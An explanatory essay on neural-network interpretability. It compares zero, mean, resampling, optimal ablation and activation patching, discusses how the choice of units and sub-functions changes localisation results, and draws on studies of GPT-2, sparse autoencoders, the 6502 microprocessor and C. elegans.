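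Whether two units appear redundant also depends on the score. Suppose two units each add 2 to a lead that would otherwise be 0. They do not interact when scored by the lead. Either unit alone raises the probability by 0.38, but the two together raise it by only 0.48. The interaction in probability is therefore −0.28, and each unit looks like a partial backup for the other. Removing either one alone has no effect on accuracy.

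Scoring by probability can also miss harmful units, because probability cannot fall below zero. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.0005 on the corrupted prompt. Two heads known to work against that name could hardly lower its probability further, so patching missed both when scored by probability but found them when scored by the lead.

### How far the results move

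Zhang and Nanda also showed that the choice of score can change where a function appears to be located. They studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, comparing layers of neurons at the last word piece of the subject ("Eiffel Tower" in the example) with the same layers at its middle pieces. When they corrupted the subject with random noise and scored by probability, the total effect at the last piece was 1.74 times that at the middle pieces. When they scored by the lead instead, the ratio was 0.77, so the middle pieces appeared more important.

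The method of corruption also affected the results. Noise produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16, as earlier researchers had reported, but swapping the subject for a similar one made the peak far less distinct. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal operation. In GPT-2 small, the attention heads called name movers normally give the correct name an average of 58 per cent of their attention. Under noise, they gave the two names 26 and 21 per cent. Swapping the names preserved the usual attention pattern but reversed the names' roles.

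Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined the reverse experiment, in which researchers remove everything except a "circuit", a set of heads and connections that supposedly performs a task. The team that first traced the name circuit reported that it preserved 87 per cent of the lead on its own. Resampling the other heads instead of setting them to their means lowered that figure, and removing individual connections instead of whole heads raised the median well above 100 per cent.

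The score also depends on whether the leads are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. If the lead falls from 4 to 3 on one prompt and rises from 0.1 to 0.3 on another, the average lead keeps 80 per cent of its original size, but the percentages kept on each prompt average 188. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of discrepancy in the name circuit.

Their sports experiment is a clear example of spoofing. A model had to say whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. Setting its activations to their means reduced accuracy to about 33 per cent (chance). Replacing them with activations from a prompt about a player of another sport reduced it to 0, because the inserted activations pushed the model towards a wrong answer.

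Miller and colleagues also found a real example like the unit that is always 5. Researchers had built a tiny network from a known program that reports what share of the letters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input, so resampling the connection has no effect, but zeroing it breaks the program. Three automatic search methods had seemed unable to find the correct circuit because earlier researchers had defined it with zero ablation and searched for it with resampling. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

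*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on the same tasks and models. Each method ranks a model's connections. At many circuit sizes, the benchmark keeps the top-ranked connections, patches the rest from matched inputs, and measures how far the circuit's lead is from the full model's. A perfect score is 0, and random circuits score about 0.7. On the name task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching scored 0.03 with matched inputs, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants.

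Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that matched inputs have an advantage here, because the benchmark itself patches from matched inputs. They also tested a model trained to contain a known circuit, so they could check the ranking directly. On that model, means scored 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and matched inputs 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is only one model, but it suggests that much of the large gap in GPT-2 comes from the way the benchmark removes connections.

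Averaging the gradient over several points improved the estimate, lowering the score for the name task in the model Qwen-2.5 from 0.15 to at best 0.01, where lower is better. Exact patching did worse, scoring 0.49. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for the exact method, which also has the usual weakness of single lesions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked well in a later competition on the same benchmark.

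### Level and contrast

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, explains exactly when patching and ablation disagree about the same unit in a simplified network. The network's score is a sum, to which a unit with activation h and weight β adds βh. Ablating the unit changes the score by −βh, while patching in its activation h′ from a matched input changes the score by β(h′ − h). The first effect depends only on the unit's current contribution and the second on how much that contribution differs between the two inputs, so either effect can be large when the other is small.

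For example, suppose two units with weight 1 each have an activation of −½ on the current input. The score is −1, which is negative, so the network answers "no". On the matched input both activations are 1, the score is 2, and the answer is "yes". Patching either unit into the current run raises the score to ½ and changes the answer. Ablating either unit raises it only to −½, and the answer remains "no". Each unit therefore looks decisive under patching but dispensable under ablation. These results could be mistaken for self-repair, although nothing in the network compensates for the ablated unit. The constant unit h is the opposite case, with a level of 5 and a contrast of 0.

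The disagreement does not arise because Khemais ablates units by editing weights while patching overrides activations. For a single component, editing its weights has exactly the same effect as overriding its output with the corresponding value. The formulas also assume that removing one unit leaves the others' contributions unchanged. In small trained transformers, the more badly this assumption failed, the less well the simplified model tended to predict the effects of ablation (rank correlation −0.83 over 39 sets of ablated components).

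### Matching the intervention to the question

Zero ablation is appropriate for testing whether the network needs everything a unit supplies, including a constant. Miller and colleagues recommend it to anyone who wants the name circuit to include the components that determine that a name should come next. Zero ablation also needs no matched inputs. It does not show whether an engineer can safely delete a neuron, because the engineer can add the neuron's average contribution to the next layer's constants. For example, deleting h and changing the next unit's −5 to 0 leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

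Mean ablation tests that kind of deletion directly. More generally, it tests whether a network depends on the part of a unit's activation that varies across inputs. The information it removes depends on which inputs are averaged. An average over sentences with the same structure but different names preserves information about the structure, which suits a study of how the model predicts one name rather than another.

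Resampling is well suited to testing a claim that some difference between inputs does not matter to a unit. If a unit supposedly detects only whether a number is even, replacing its activation on 4 with its activation on 18 should leave the output unchanged. The unit's mean activation would be a poor substitute, since the unit may never take that value. Miller and colleagues describe causal scrubbing, a general method for testing explanations by resampling.

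Optimal ablation is the most defensible choice for ranking units by how much the network depends on their information, especially for broad abilities that have no natural matched inputs. In Li and Janson's test on the name task, its ranking of components was the closest to the ranking from matched inputs, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation. Its drawback is that it requires a separate optimisation for each unit or set of units removed.

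Activation patching is the most precise way to find which units carry a particular distinction, provided that the experimenter can construct good pairs of inputs. The pair then becomes part of the definition of the function. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a matched sentence in which a random name replaces one of the original names. Patching from that sentence measures how the model ranks the correct name above a random one, which is a different function from producing the correct name.

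## Choosing the units: neurons, groups of neurons or directions

An experimenter can ablate or patch any quantity computed from a layer's activations, not only the activation of a single neuron. Suppose again that two neurons, with activations h₁ and h₂, each mix the signals for two functions, X and Y. Later layers perform X using u = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and Y using v = (h₁ − h₂)/√2, where u and v vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1.

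Silencing neuron 1 turns u into (u − v)/2 and v into (v − u)/2. Each function keeps half of its own signal and receives half of the other's with the sign reversed. The average squared errors are:

| Removed | Error in u (function X) | Error in v (function Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Neuron 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Direction u | 1 | 0 |
| Direction v | 0 | 1 |

Each function has a localisation index of 0 if the units are neurons, because it is split equally across them, and an index of 1 if the units are the two directions. This can happen in a layer of any size. Saha and colleagues point out that a rotation can spread two independent computations over every neuron and still keep their subspaces separate.

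Neurons are not an arbitrary choice of axes, because a layer applies its function f to each neuron separately. Rotating the inputs to f would therefore change what the network computes. No such function acts on the individual entries of the running total that connects the layers of a language model, so there is less reason to expect those entries to be meaningful units.

### More features than neurons

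A network can also represent more features (properties of its input) than a layer has neurons, an arrangement called superposition. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles to each other. For example, two neurons can represent three features along directions 120 degrees apart. A feature of strength 1 gives a reading of 1 along its own direction and −½ along the other two. If the next layer sets negative readings to zero, it recovers any feature that occurs alone. If two features of strength 1 occur together, they interfere, and the reading for each falls to ½.

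Superposition makes it harder to lesion one feature without affecting others. Removing one of the three directions lowers the reading of each remaining feature from 1 to ¾. The damage can be much smaller in a large layer, because random directions in a space of 768 dimensions are almost perpendicular. Removing one of them weakens the reading along another by an average of 1/768.

### Reordering, rotating and stretching

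To find out whether two functions A and B are separable, Saha and colleagues look for a matrix Q that converts the activations h into three blocks:

z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res]

The last block holds whatever neither function claims. They try three families of matrices, each of which includes the one before it:

- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so it succeeds only if the functions use different neurons.
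- An orthogonal matrix rotates the activation space, so the functions may use different directions, provided that these are perpendicular.
- An invertible linear map may also stretch and skew the space. Saha and colleagues limit its condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest.

A rotation is enough to separate the functions in the two-neuron example above, but other cases need a more general linear map. One such case is h₁ = x + y and h₂ = y, where X uses x and Y uses y. Silencing neuron 1 destroys X and spares Y, but silencing neuron 2 damages both, and no rotation does better. The map z_A = h₁ − h₂ and z_B = h₂ separates them exactly, with a condition number of about 2.6. If h₂ were 0.001y, a linear map could still separate the functions, but its condition number would have to be about 2,000. The limit on the condition number is meant to exclude separations that depend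 on such tiny differences, although some maps in the vision experiments had condition numbers of about 10,000.

For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues recorded the activations during two tasks and trained Q together with two linear readouts. One readout had to produce the correct output for task A from z_A alone, and the other had to do so for task B from z_B alone. They then ran the network on new trials, setting one block to zero at every time step before converting z back into activations. These lesions tested whether each block was necessary for its task, since training had already made it sufficient. During training, they periodically measured how selective the damage was and kept the version of Q that scored best, which favours a positive result.

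They summarise the outcome in a double-dissociation index:

DDI = max(0, smaller targeted loss − larger collateral loss)

A targeted loss is the fall in accuracy on the task that the lesion should impair, and a collateral loss is the fall on the other task. In one experiment, ten networks were cued to judge either the motion or the colour of a display. Their average accuracy was 87.2 per cent on each task. Removing the motion subspace lowered accuracy by 36.4 points for motion and 3.6 for colour, while removing the colour subspace lowered it by 31.4 points for colour and 2.6 for motion. On these averages, the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.28. Guessing is right half the time, so the index would be only about 0.37 even if each lesion completely destroyed its target ability and left the other intact. Permutations and rotations scored close to zero.

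Removing the residual block lowered scores on both tasks by about 15 points. The two functions are therefore separable, but they also share mechanisms outside both subspaces.

The best-known case concerns networks of 256 neurons that learned 11 tasks. Earlier researchers had found clusters of specialised neurons when f was softplus, whose output is always positive, but not when it was tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. Saha and colleagues compared a task that requires a response opposite to a stimulus with one that requires choosing the stronger of two stimuli:

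| Units | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions from a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

An experimenter who lesioned only neurons would conclude that the tanh network is not modular. Searching for a better assignment of its neurons to the two tasks raised the index only to 0.08. The softplus column also shows that these scores are not upper limits. Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear map must do at least as well as the best rotation, but training does not necessarily find the best linear map.

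The evidence from vision and language models is weaker because it comes from retrieval tests rather than from damage to behaviour. Saha and colleagues trained Q on pairs of inputs that share one property and differ in another, such as two scenes painted in the same style. They checked whether an image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace shared its style. In Swin-Base, an image classifier, neighbours with the same style were 16.1 times as common in the style subspace as in the content subspace when Q was a linear map. The ratio was 7.2 for a rotation and 1.1 for a permutation. In the language model Pythia 410M, linear maps and rotations also separated syntax from meaning far better than permutations did.

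These tests show what information a subspace contains, which may differ from what the model uses. In the motion and colour networks, for example, a single direction predicted the strength of the motion well (R² = 0.77), but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues have not tested whether a vision model uses its content subspace, but they propose removing the subspace and testing whether the model can still recognise objects.

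### Could the map create the separation?

If Q is flexible enough, it might separate two functions that the network does not keep separate. Saha and colleagues tested this in the motion and colour networks, where the learned maps had an average index of 0.26. Random maps with the same set of stretches scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. In the networks with 11 tasks, pairs of tasks that share their core computation never scored above about 0.05, even with the most favourable settings. The method also failed to separate the exact content of a picture of a digit from the digit's identity, as it should, because the content determines the identity.

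These controls make it unlikely that linear flexibility alone produced the dissociations. With unrestricted maps, the objection holds completely. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study distributed alignment search. The experimenter first proposes an algorithm, such as "note the order of the two names, then choose between them". The search then trains a map of the activations so that patching one block of z changes the network's output as changing one variable would change the algorithm's.

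Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can be aligned with any network that performs the task. The proof mainly assumes that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some activation that produces it. A sufficiently complicated map can then recover the whole input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and select an activation that leads to the required answer, so the map performs the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network.

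The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. Sutter and colleagues also learned maps in practice. On a version of the "Mary" and "John" name task, non-linear maps achieved perfect alignment on new examples in untrained Pythia models. Linear maps approached perfect alignment only in the fully trained model.

A claim that two functions are separable must therefore specify which maps are allowed. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, but there is a practical reason to allow only linear maps. A neuron first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can use a linearly available quantity without further processing.

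### Directions that only an intervention activates

Even a linear method can identify a direction that the intact network does not use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network whose three hidden neurons, h₁, h₂ and h₃, have activations (x, 0, x) for an input x. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. h₁ has no effect on the output, h₂ is always 0, and h₃ carries the signal.

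If we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the direction (h₁ + h₂)/√2 from a run on x = 5, the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 5, as if the input had been 5. This happens because neuron 1 differs between the two inputs, and the patch carries part of that difference over to neuron 2, which can influence the output. The intact network never makes this connection. Ablation is misleading in the same way. Setting this direction to zero gives (½, −½, 1) and an output of 0, which is also the output when neuron 3 is silenced.

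Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that represents which of the two names comes first. In layer 8, they searched both among the ordinary neurons and in the running total after the layer. The table shows how far patching reduced the model's lead for the correct name, where more than 100 per cent reverses the average preference:

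| What they patched | Neurons of layer 8 | Running total after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that has no effect on the output of the next set of weights. For the direction in the running total, Makelov and colleagues used the weights of the three name mover heads as a stand-in for that next set. The direction among the neurons owed most of its effect to its disconnected part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. They could even find an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. The direction in the running total is more credible because its effect remained when its disconnected part was removed, and because the heads known to supply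 the position signal write to it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test also rejects good explanations. In the three-neuron network, even the direction of neuron 3 has a disconnected part, because a change in h₃ can be offset by a change in h₂. Removing this part and patching as before gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They regard the supposed illusions as facts about distributed representations, and point out that the learned direction in layer 8 made the model choose the other name in only 4.2 per cent of cases.

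The objection to the test is sound, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the three-neuron network would swap the roles of the genuine and illusory directions. They also accept that the GPT-2 result can be described as two subspaces in the layer whose effects normally cancel, but they find it implausible that so many layers would contain such a pair. On either description, the layer as a whole does not pass on the position signal, so it would be a mistake to locate the function there.

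*Whose Effect Is It?* generalises the comparison with the whole activation into a check. It proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction. For the neurons of layer 8, that opposing effect must be about 55 percentage points.

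Training encourages such results when it keeps rewarding larger effects. In one sentiment task, a learned direction just before the output of the model Qwen2.5-0.5B had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. Changing only the training objective, to match the effect the network itself produces, removed most of the excess across the models tested. By this standard, even the more credible direction in GPT-2 has an inflated score, because 140.7 per cent exceeds 123.6 per cent. The check misses some illusions, such as the misleading direction in the three-neuron network, which has exactly the same effect as the whole activation.

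### Groups defined by wiring

Another way to choose units is to group neurons by their connections before looking at any function. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) treated image classifiers as graphs in which strong weights link neurons closely, and used an algorithm to divide each graph into clusters with strong internal links. In a second version, the links represented correlations between activations. They compared the part of each cluster within a layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer.

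An unusually large number of clusters caused more damage when removed than random groups did. On average, however, clusters mattered more than random groups in the classifier VGG-16 but slightly less in ResNet18.

Hod and colleagues tested whether the clusters had coherent functions under two definitions of a function, and the results differed. If a cluster served particular classes, removing it should harm performance on some classes much more than on others. In all twenty combinations of network and clustering method, the damage was on average more even across classes than when random groups were removed. They also generated pictures designed to excite a whole group at once, and in most networks the clusters responded to such pictures more strongly than random groups did. They conclude that the clusters are coherent with respect to input features but not class labels. The second test measures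 only what a cluster responds to, so it does not show whether the network depends on the cluster to process those features.

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built modules into a network's wiring and tested when they specialised. Structural modules guaranteed specialised functions only when the modules were extremely separated. Specialisation required an environment whose features were meaningfully separable, and it emerged more readily when the network's resources were limited. It also changed over time as information passed between the modules. Researchers can therefore use a wiring diagram to choose which groups of neurons to lesion, but they still need the lesions to test whether those groups have specialised functions.

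### Units learned without naming functions

All the learned subspaces so far required the experimenter to name the functions first. A sparse autoencoder needs only a collection of activations. It is a small network that rewrites each activation x as a sum of learned directions, using as few of them as possible:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Here dᵢ is a direction, fᵢ is the strength of the corresponding "latent" on this input, and b is a constant. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number or size of active latents. Because m can be much larger than the number of neurons, the method can in principle recover features in superposition. An experimenter can lesion latent i by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activation. The part of the activation that the sum does not reconstruct belongs to no latent, so contributions assigned only to latents may leave out part of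 the network's performance.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' hope that a large enough autoencoder would find a network's true units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further. They compared autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. Inserting some latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one improved its reconstructions, so the smaller one had missed information. Inserting others made the reconstructions worse because they duplicated information the smaller one already had.

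Some latents in a larger autoencoder are combinations of several latents from a smaller one, so enlarging an autoencoder does more than add missing units or divide coarse ones more finely. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first, and it broke down a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

If objects come in three colours and three shapes, a small autoencoder can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and it needs two active latents to describe a blue square. A larger autoencoder can have nine latents, one for each combination, and it needs only one active latent. The penalty on active latents therefore favours the combinations, even though they add no information.

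This choice can reverse a ranking of functions by localisation. Suppose a function's contribution is divided equally among the k of N latents that represent it, so that its localisation index is √((N − k)/(k(N − 1))):

| Function | Index with six latents | Index with nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting blue | 1 | 0.5 |
| Detecting a blue square | 0.63 | 1 |

Detecting blue is the more localised function when the autoencoder has six latents and the less localised when it has nine, although the network is the same. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they recommend choosing the size of the autoencoder to suit the task.

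A newer approach, which *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies to language models, divides the weights instead of the activations. Methods of this kind write the weights as a sum of simple components and look for a sum in which each input needs as few components as possible. In the first two-neuron example, the weights that compute u and v are

W = (1/√2) × [1 1; 1 −1]

where the first row computes u and the second computes v. Splitting W into its two columns gives one component per neuron, while splitting it into its two rows gives one component per function. Both sums reproduce W exactly. But on an input where v is 0, the network needs both columns and only the first row, so the criterion selects the split by function without anyone having named the functions.

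Lesioning a component of the weights is also more selective than lesioning a direction in activation space. Deleting the first row stops this computation of u, but other parts of the network can still compute u from the same two neurons. Removing the direction u from the activations prevents every part of the network from doing so.

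## Choosing the functions: how behaviour is divided into sub-functions

Changing the units from neurons to directions can turn a distributed function into a localised one. Changing the functions can do the same while the units stay as they are. Suppose that unit 1 alone supports function X and unit 2 alone supports function Y, so each function has a localisation index of 1. Another experimenter, who knows nothing of X and Y, scores the same network on two mixed tests:

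P = ¾X + ¼Y

Q = ¼X + ¾Y

P might be an exam in which three quarters of the marks depend on X. The mixed scores carry the same information as the original ones, because X = (3P − Q)/2 and Y = (3Q − P)/2. By the additivity of the Shapley value, a unit's contribution to a mixture is the same mixture of its separate contributions:

| Score | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Localisation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 |
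| Y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ¾X + ¼Y | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| ¼X + ¾Y | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.5 |
| ½X + ½Y | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

A test that gives weight w to X and the rest to Y has an index of |2w − 1|. The choice of test questions can therefore produce any value from 0 to 1, and each value is correct for the score that its test produces.

Someone who started with P and Q could also unmix them and conclude that the network was perfectly localised. For N units and N scores, some mixtures of the scores assign each function to a single unit whenever the contribution matrix has an inverse, as most square tables of measurements do. The existence of such mixtures therefore provides very little information about a network.

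Unmixing can suggest a localisation that a single lesion contradicts. Suppose X needs both A and B, while Y needs only A. The contributions of A and B are (½, ½) for X and (1, 0) for Y, so the score 2X − Y has contributions of (0, 1) and an index of 1. But removing A from the intact network lowers this score from 1 to 0. A's contribution is zero because A raises the score by 1 when B is present and lowers it by 1 when B is missing, and these effects average to zero. It is also unclear what a network that does well at 2X − Y is doing. An experimenter therefore needs some reason other than the index to treat a score as a function.

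### Three games as functions

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a processor whose functions engineers already knew. They used a simulation, built from microscope photographs of the chip, that reproduces the state of each of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to run old video games. They treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviours. They then lesioned each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and counted a behaviour as lost if the processor never drew the game's first frame.

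| Effect of the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games lost | 1,560 |
| Two games lost | 200 |
| One game lost | 186 |
| No game lost | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) On the usual reading, the 186 transistors in the third row are specific to one game, and some might be taken for "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading".

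The processor repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and changes its internal state or communicates with the outside world. Registers hold the internal state, one byte each, and an arithmetic unit adds and subtracts. The arithmetic unit's adder is made of one-bit adders, which are built from logic gates, which are built from transistors. A game is a list of instructions for these circuits, and no part of the chip is devoted to it. A transistor can still seem specific to Donkey Kong if it belongs to a circuit that the other two games happen not to need before their first frame.

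A toy processor illustrates the problem. It has three circuits: a fetcher, an adder and a shifter, which moves the digits of a number sideways. Game 1 needs the fetcher and the adder, Game 2 needs the fetcher and the shifter, and a new game needs all three.

| Circuit removed | Game 1 | Game 2 | New game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetcher | fails | fails | fails |
| Adder | fails | runs | fails |
| Shifter | runs | fails | fails |

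An experimenter who has tested only the first two games will call the adder the Game 1 circuit and the shifter the Game 2 circuit. We can't use those labels to make predictions about the new game, but we can use the labels "adds" and "shifts" once we know which operations the new game uses.

Fakhar and Hilgetag cite the microprocessor study as evidence against lesioning one element at a time. Lesioning elements in combination would reveal any spare circuits, but it would not correct a poor choice of functions. In the toy processor, the Shapley values of the fetcher, adder and shifter are (½, ½, 0) for Game 1 and (½, 0, ½) for Game 2, so the adder still appears to contribute half of Game 1 and nothing to Game 2.

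### Finding the adders without the blueprint

Jonas and Kording probably could not have discovered the adders from their experiments alone. Three games can produce only eight patterns of success and failure, so their lesions could sort the transistors into at most eight groups. Two of those groups, the transistors that every game needs and those that none needs, contain 89 per cent of the total. Twenty short programs could in principle produce more than a million patterns. Transistors whose lesions break exactly the same programs would then be good candidates for belonging to one circuit.

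Jonas and Kording argue that lesioning the processor would have been far more informative if they had controlled the exact code it was running, for example by making it repeat one mathematical operation at every step. But even a single add instruction involves fetching, decoding and storing as well as adding, so an experimenter would still have to isolate each step by comparing instructions that differ only in that step.

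Jonas and Kording also looked for functions in the chip's activity. They recorded all the transistors while the processor started Space Invaders, then used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activity as a sum of a few patterns with no negative entries. They chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable result, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose engineers knew. Some patterns followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the machine, but they did not identify the adders or registers. Jonas and Kording attribute this to the narrow range of activity during start-up, the method's restriction to linear relationships, and its inability to represent a hierarchy.

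The wiring was somewhat more helpful. In the region containing three of the registers, an algorithm that grouped transistors by their connections found a group that controls whether those registers read data from a shared line or write data to it. But someone who did not already know what a register was would have had trouble recognising what the group did. Jonas and Kording remark that they could have searched for adders if they had known just that processors contain them.

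### Functions from a table of contributions

Kaufman and colleagues used lesions instead of activity to try to find structure in behaviour. They reanalysed experiments on the worm *C. elegans*, which moves towards the highest concentration of a chemical that attracts it. Cornelia Bargmann and Robert Horvitz had used a laser to destroy up to eight pairs of sensory neurons in various combinations. They placed each worm on a plate with an attractant on one side and a control spot on the other, then calculated a score by subtracting how often worms reached the control spot from how often they reached the attractant.

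The experiments covered 31 of the 256 possible combinations of intact and destroyed pairs. Kaufman and colleagues trained a predictor to estimate the results for the other 225 and calculated Shapley values for four attractants: serotonin, chlorine, biotin and cAMP, a signalling molecule. On combinations left out of the training, the predictor explained 65 to 80 per cent of the variance, depending on the attractant.

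The ASE pair of neurons contributed most to all four tasks. Contributions to the serotonin task were the most evenly spread. The ASH pair had a negative contribution, which fits later experiments showing that it helps the worm avoid toxic chemicals. A study that measures only attraction will count ASH as a hindrance because its list of functions leaves out avoidance.

Kaufman and colleagues then applied singular value decomposition to the contribution matrix. This method writes a table as a sum of components, largest first. Each component multiplies one pattern across tasks by one pattern across neurons. Two components explained 96 per cent of the variance. On these two components, the neuron pairs ASE and ASJ each stood apart from the rest, and the other six pairs formed two clusters of three. Responses to biotin and cAMP depended on the neurons in very similar ways. The response to chlorine,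 which Bargmann and Horvitz had thought similar to both, depended on them quite differently.

It is tempting to conclude that the worm has two underlying functions and that the decomposition has found them. The mixed tests P and Q show why this does not follow. Their contribution matrix, with a row for each test and a column for each unit, is [¾ ¼; ¼ ¾]. Singular value decomposition splits it as

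[¾ ¼; ¼ ¾] = [½ ½; ½ ½] + [¼ −¼; −¼ ¼]

The first component, which accounts for 80 per cent of the sum of squares, is the average of X and Y, and the second is the contrast between them. Another split is just as exact:

[¾ ¼; ¼ ¾] = [¾ 0; ¼ 0] + [0 ¼; 0 ¾]

Here the first component is X, which depends only on unit 1, and the second is Y. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns one split into the other. More generally, suppose C = TU, where T records how much each task uses each hidden function and U records how much each function relies on each unit. Then C = (TR)(R⁻¹U) for any invertible matrix R, so we can't tell from the table alone which R is right.

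Every such change can alter which functions the analysis identifies, but it leaves intact the number of components needed and the similarities between tasks, such as that between biotin and cAMP, because anyone can check these in the original table. Even the number of components is only modest evidence in the worm, since a table with four tasks can have at most four components.

Extra rules can fix the axes, but each rule must be justified separately. Banning negative numbers doesn't settle whether to use X and Y or P and Q, since both pairs give tables without negative entries, and the ban would be wrong for ASH. Preferring functions that rely on as few units as possible leads to X and Y. But the same preference would favour localised functions even in a network that had no genuinely localised ones, which is the problem already seen with lasso regression.

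Behaviour alone can also suggest a list of functions. Eich, Parker and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an ontology of cognitive processes and their neural substrates*, gave twelve tasks to adults under 40 in a brain scanner. Factor analysis, which groups scores that rise and fall together across people, reduced the twelve scores to four abilities: memory retrieval, reasoning, speed and vocabulary. The brain activity patterns also converged on four. Such agreement is not guaranteed. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* points out that similar mathematics produced the "Big Five" personality traits, which do not map robustly onto brain structure.

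### Functions as parts of an explanation

Philosophers have proposed non-statistical reasons to prefer one list of functions to another. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argues that a part has a function only relative to an explanation of something the whole system can do. Each worker on an assembly line does many things, but a worker's function is whichever of these we cite to explain how the line makes its product. If the line makes several products, a skill irrelevant to one may be the worker's function with respect to another. Cummins defines x as functioning as a φ in system s, relative to an analysis A of the capacity of s to ψ, if x can φ in s and A adequately explains how s can ψ partly by citing this ability.

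This makes it easy to invent functions. The heart pumps blood, but it also contributes the throbbing part of the circulatory system's noise, which could be counted as another function. Cummins answers that some analyses explain more than others. An analysis is more interesting if the parts' abilities are less sophisticated than the ability it explains, if they are different in kind from it, and if the organisation of the parts explains more of that ability. Explaining a noise as a sum of smaller noises does badly on all three counts. Cummins accepts that this leaves no sharp line between real functions and trivial ones.

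By these standards, "starting Donkey Kong" is a poor sub-function of "starting video games", because it is the same kind of ability and almost as complicated. Adding two bits is a better one, because it is far simpler than running a game and unlike it, and the program has to do a great deal to produce the game's graphics from such additions. The score 2X − Y is worse than either, unless someone can give an explanation that uses it.

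Cummins also denies that a part must be necessary for the function it performs. The left kidney's function is to remove waste from the blood, even though a healthy right kidney can do this alone. A single-lesion analysis would give each kidney a score near zero for removing waste, as it does for A and B in the network with the spare part.

Whether a behaviour can be usefully divided into sub-functions also depends on the system's structure. Herbert Simon introduced the concept of near-decomposability in his 1962 paper *The Architecture of Complexity*. Ylikoski's *The heuristic of decomposition and localization* explains that a system is nearly decomposable when interactions within its subsystems do more to determine the components' properties than interactions between subsystems. Psych Safety's summary of Simon's paper, also titled *The Architecture of Complexity*, gives the example of heat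 in an insulated building whose rooms contain cubicles. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, the rooms affect one another only through aggregates such as a room's average temperature, so their interactions can be described without tracking every cubicle.

We can use this idea to draw boundaries around parts, but we then have to identify their functions some other way. The boundaries also depend on how long we observe the system and how much error we accept. Ylikoski adds that if a system is not nearly decomposable, it is an open question whether people could understand it at all.

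Ylikoski mainly discusses the work of William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, who treat decomposition and localisation as research strategies. On their account, a biologist divides a system into parts and its task into operations, and guesses which part performs which operation. The simplest guess, direct localisation, assigns a whole ability to one place, as nineteenth-century phrenologists did. Even if this guess is correct, it identifies where the ability is produced without explaining how. Complex localisation divides the task into smaller and smaller operations until they match the parts. The parts need not be compact or devoted to one task, but each must do something that can be understood on its own.

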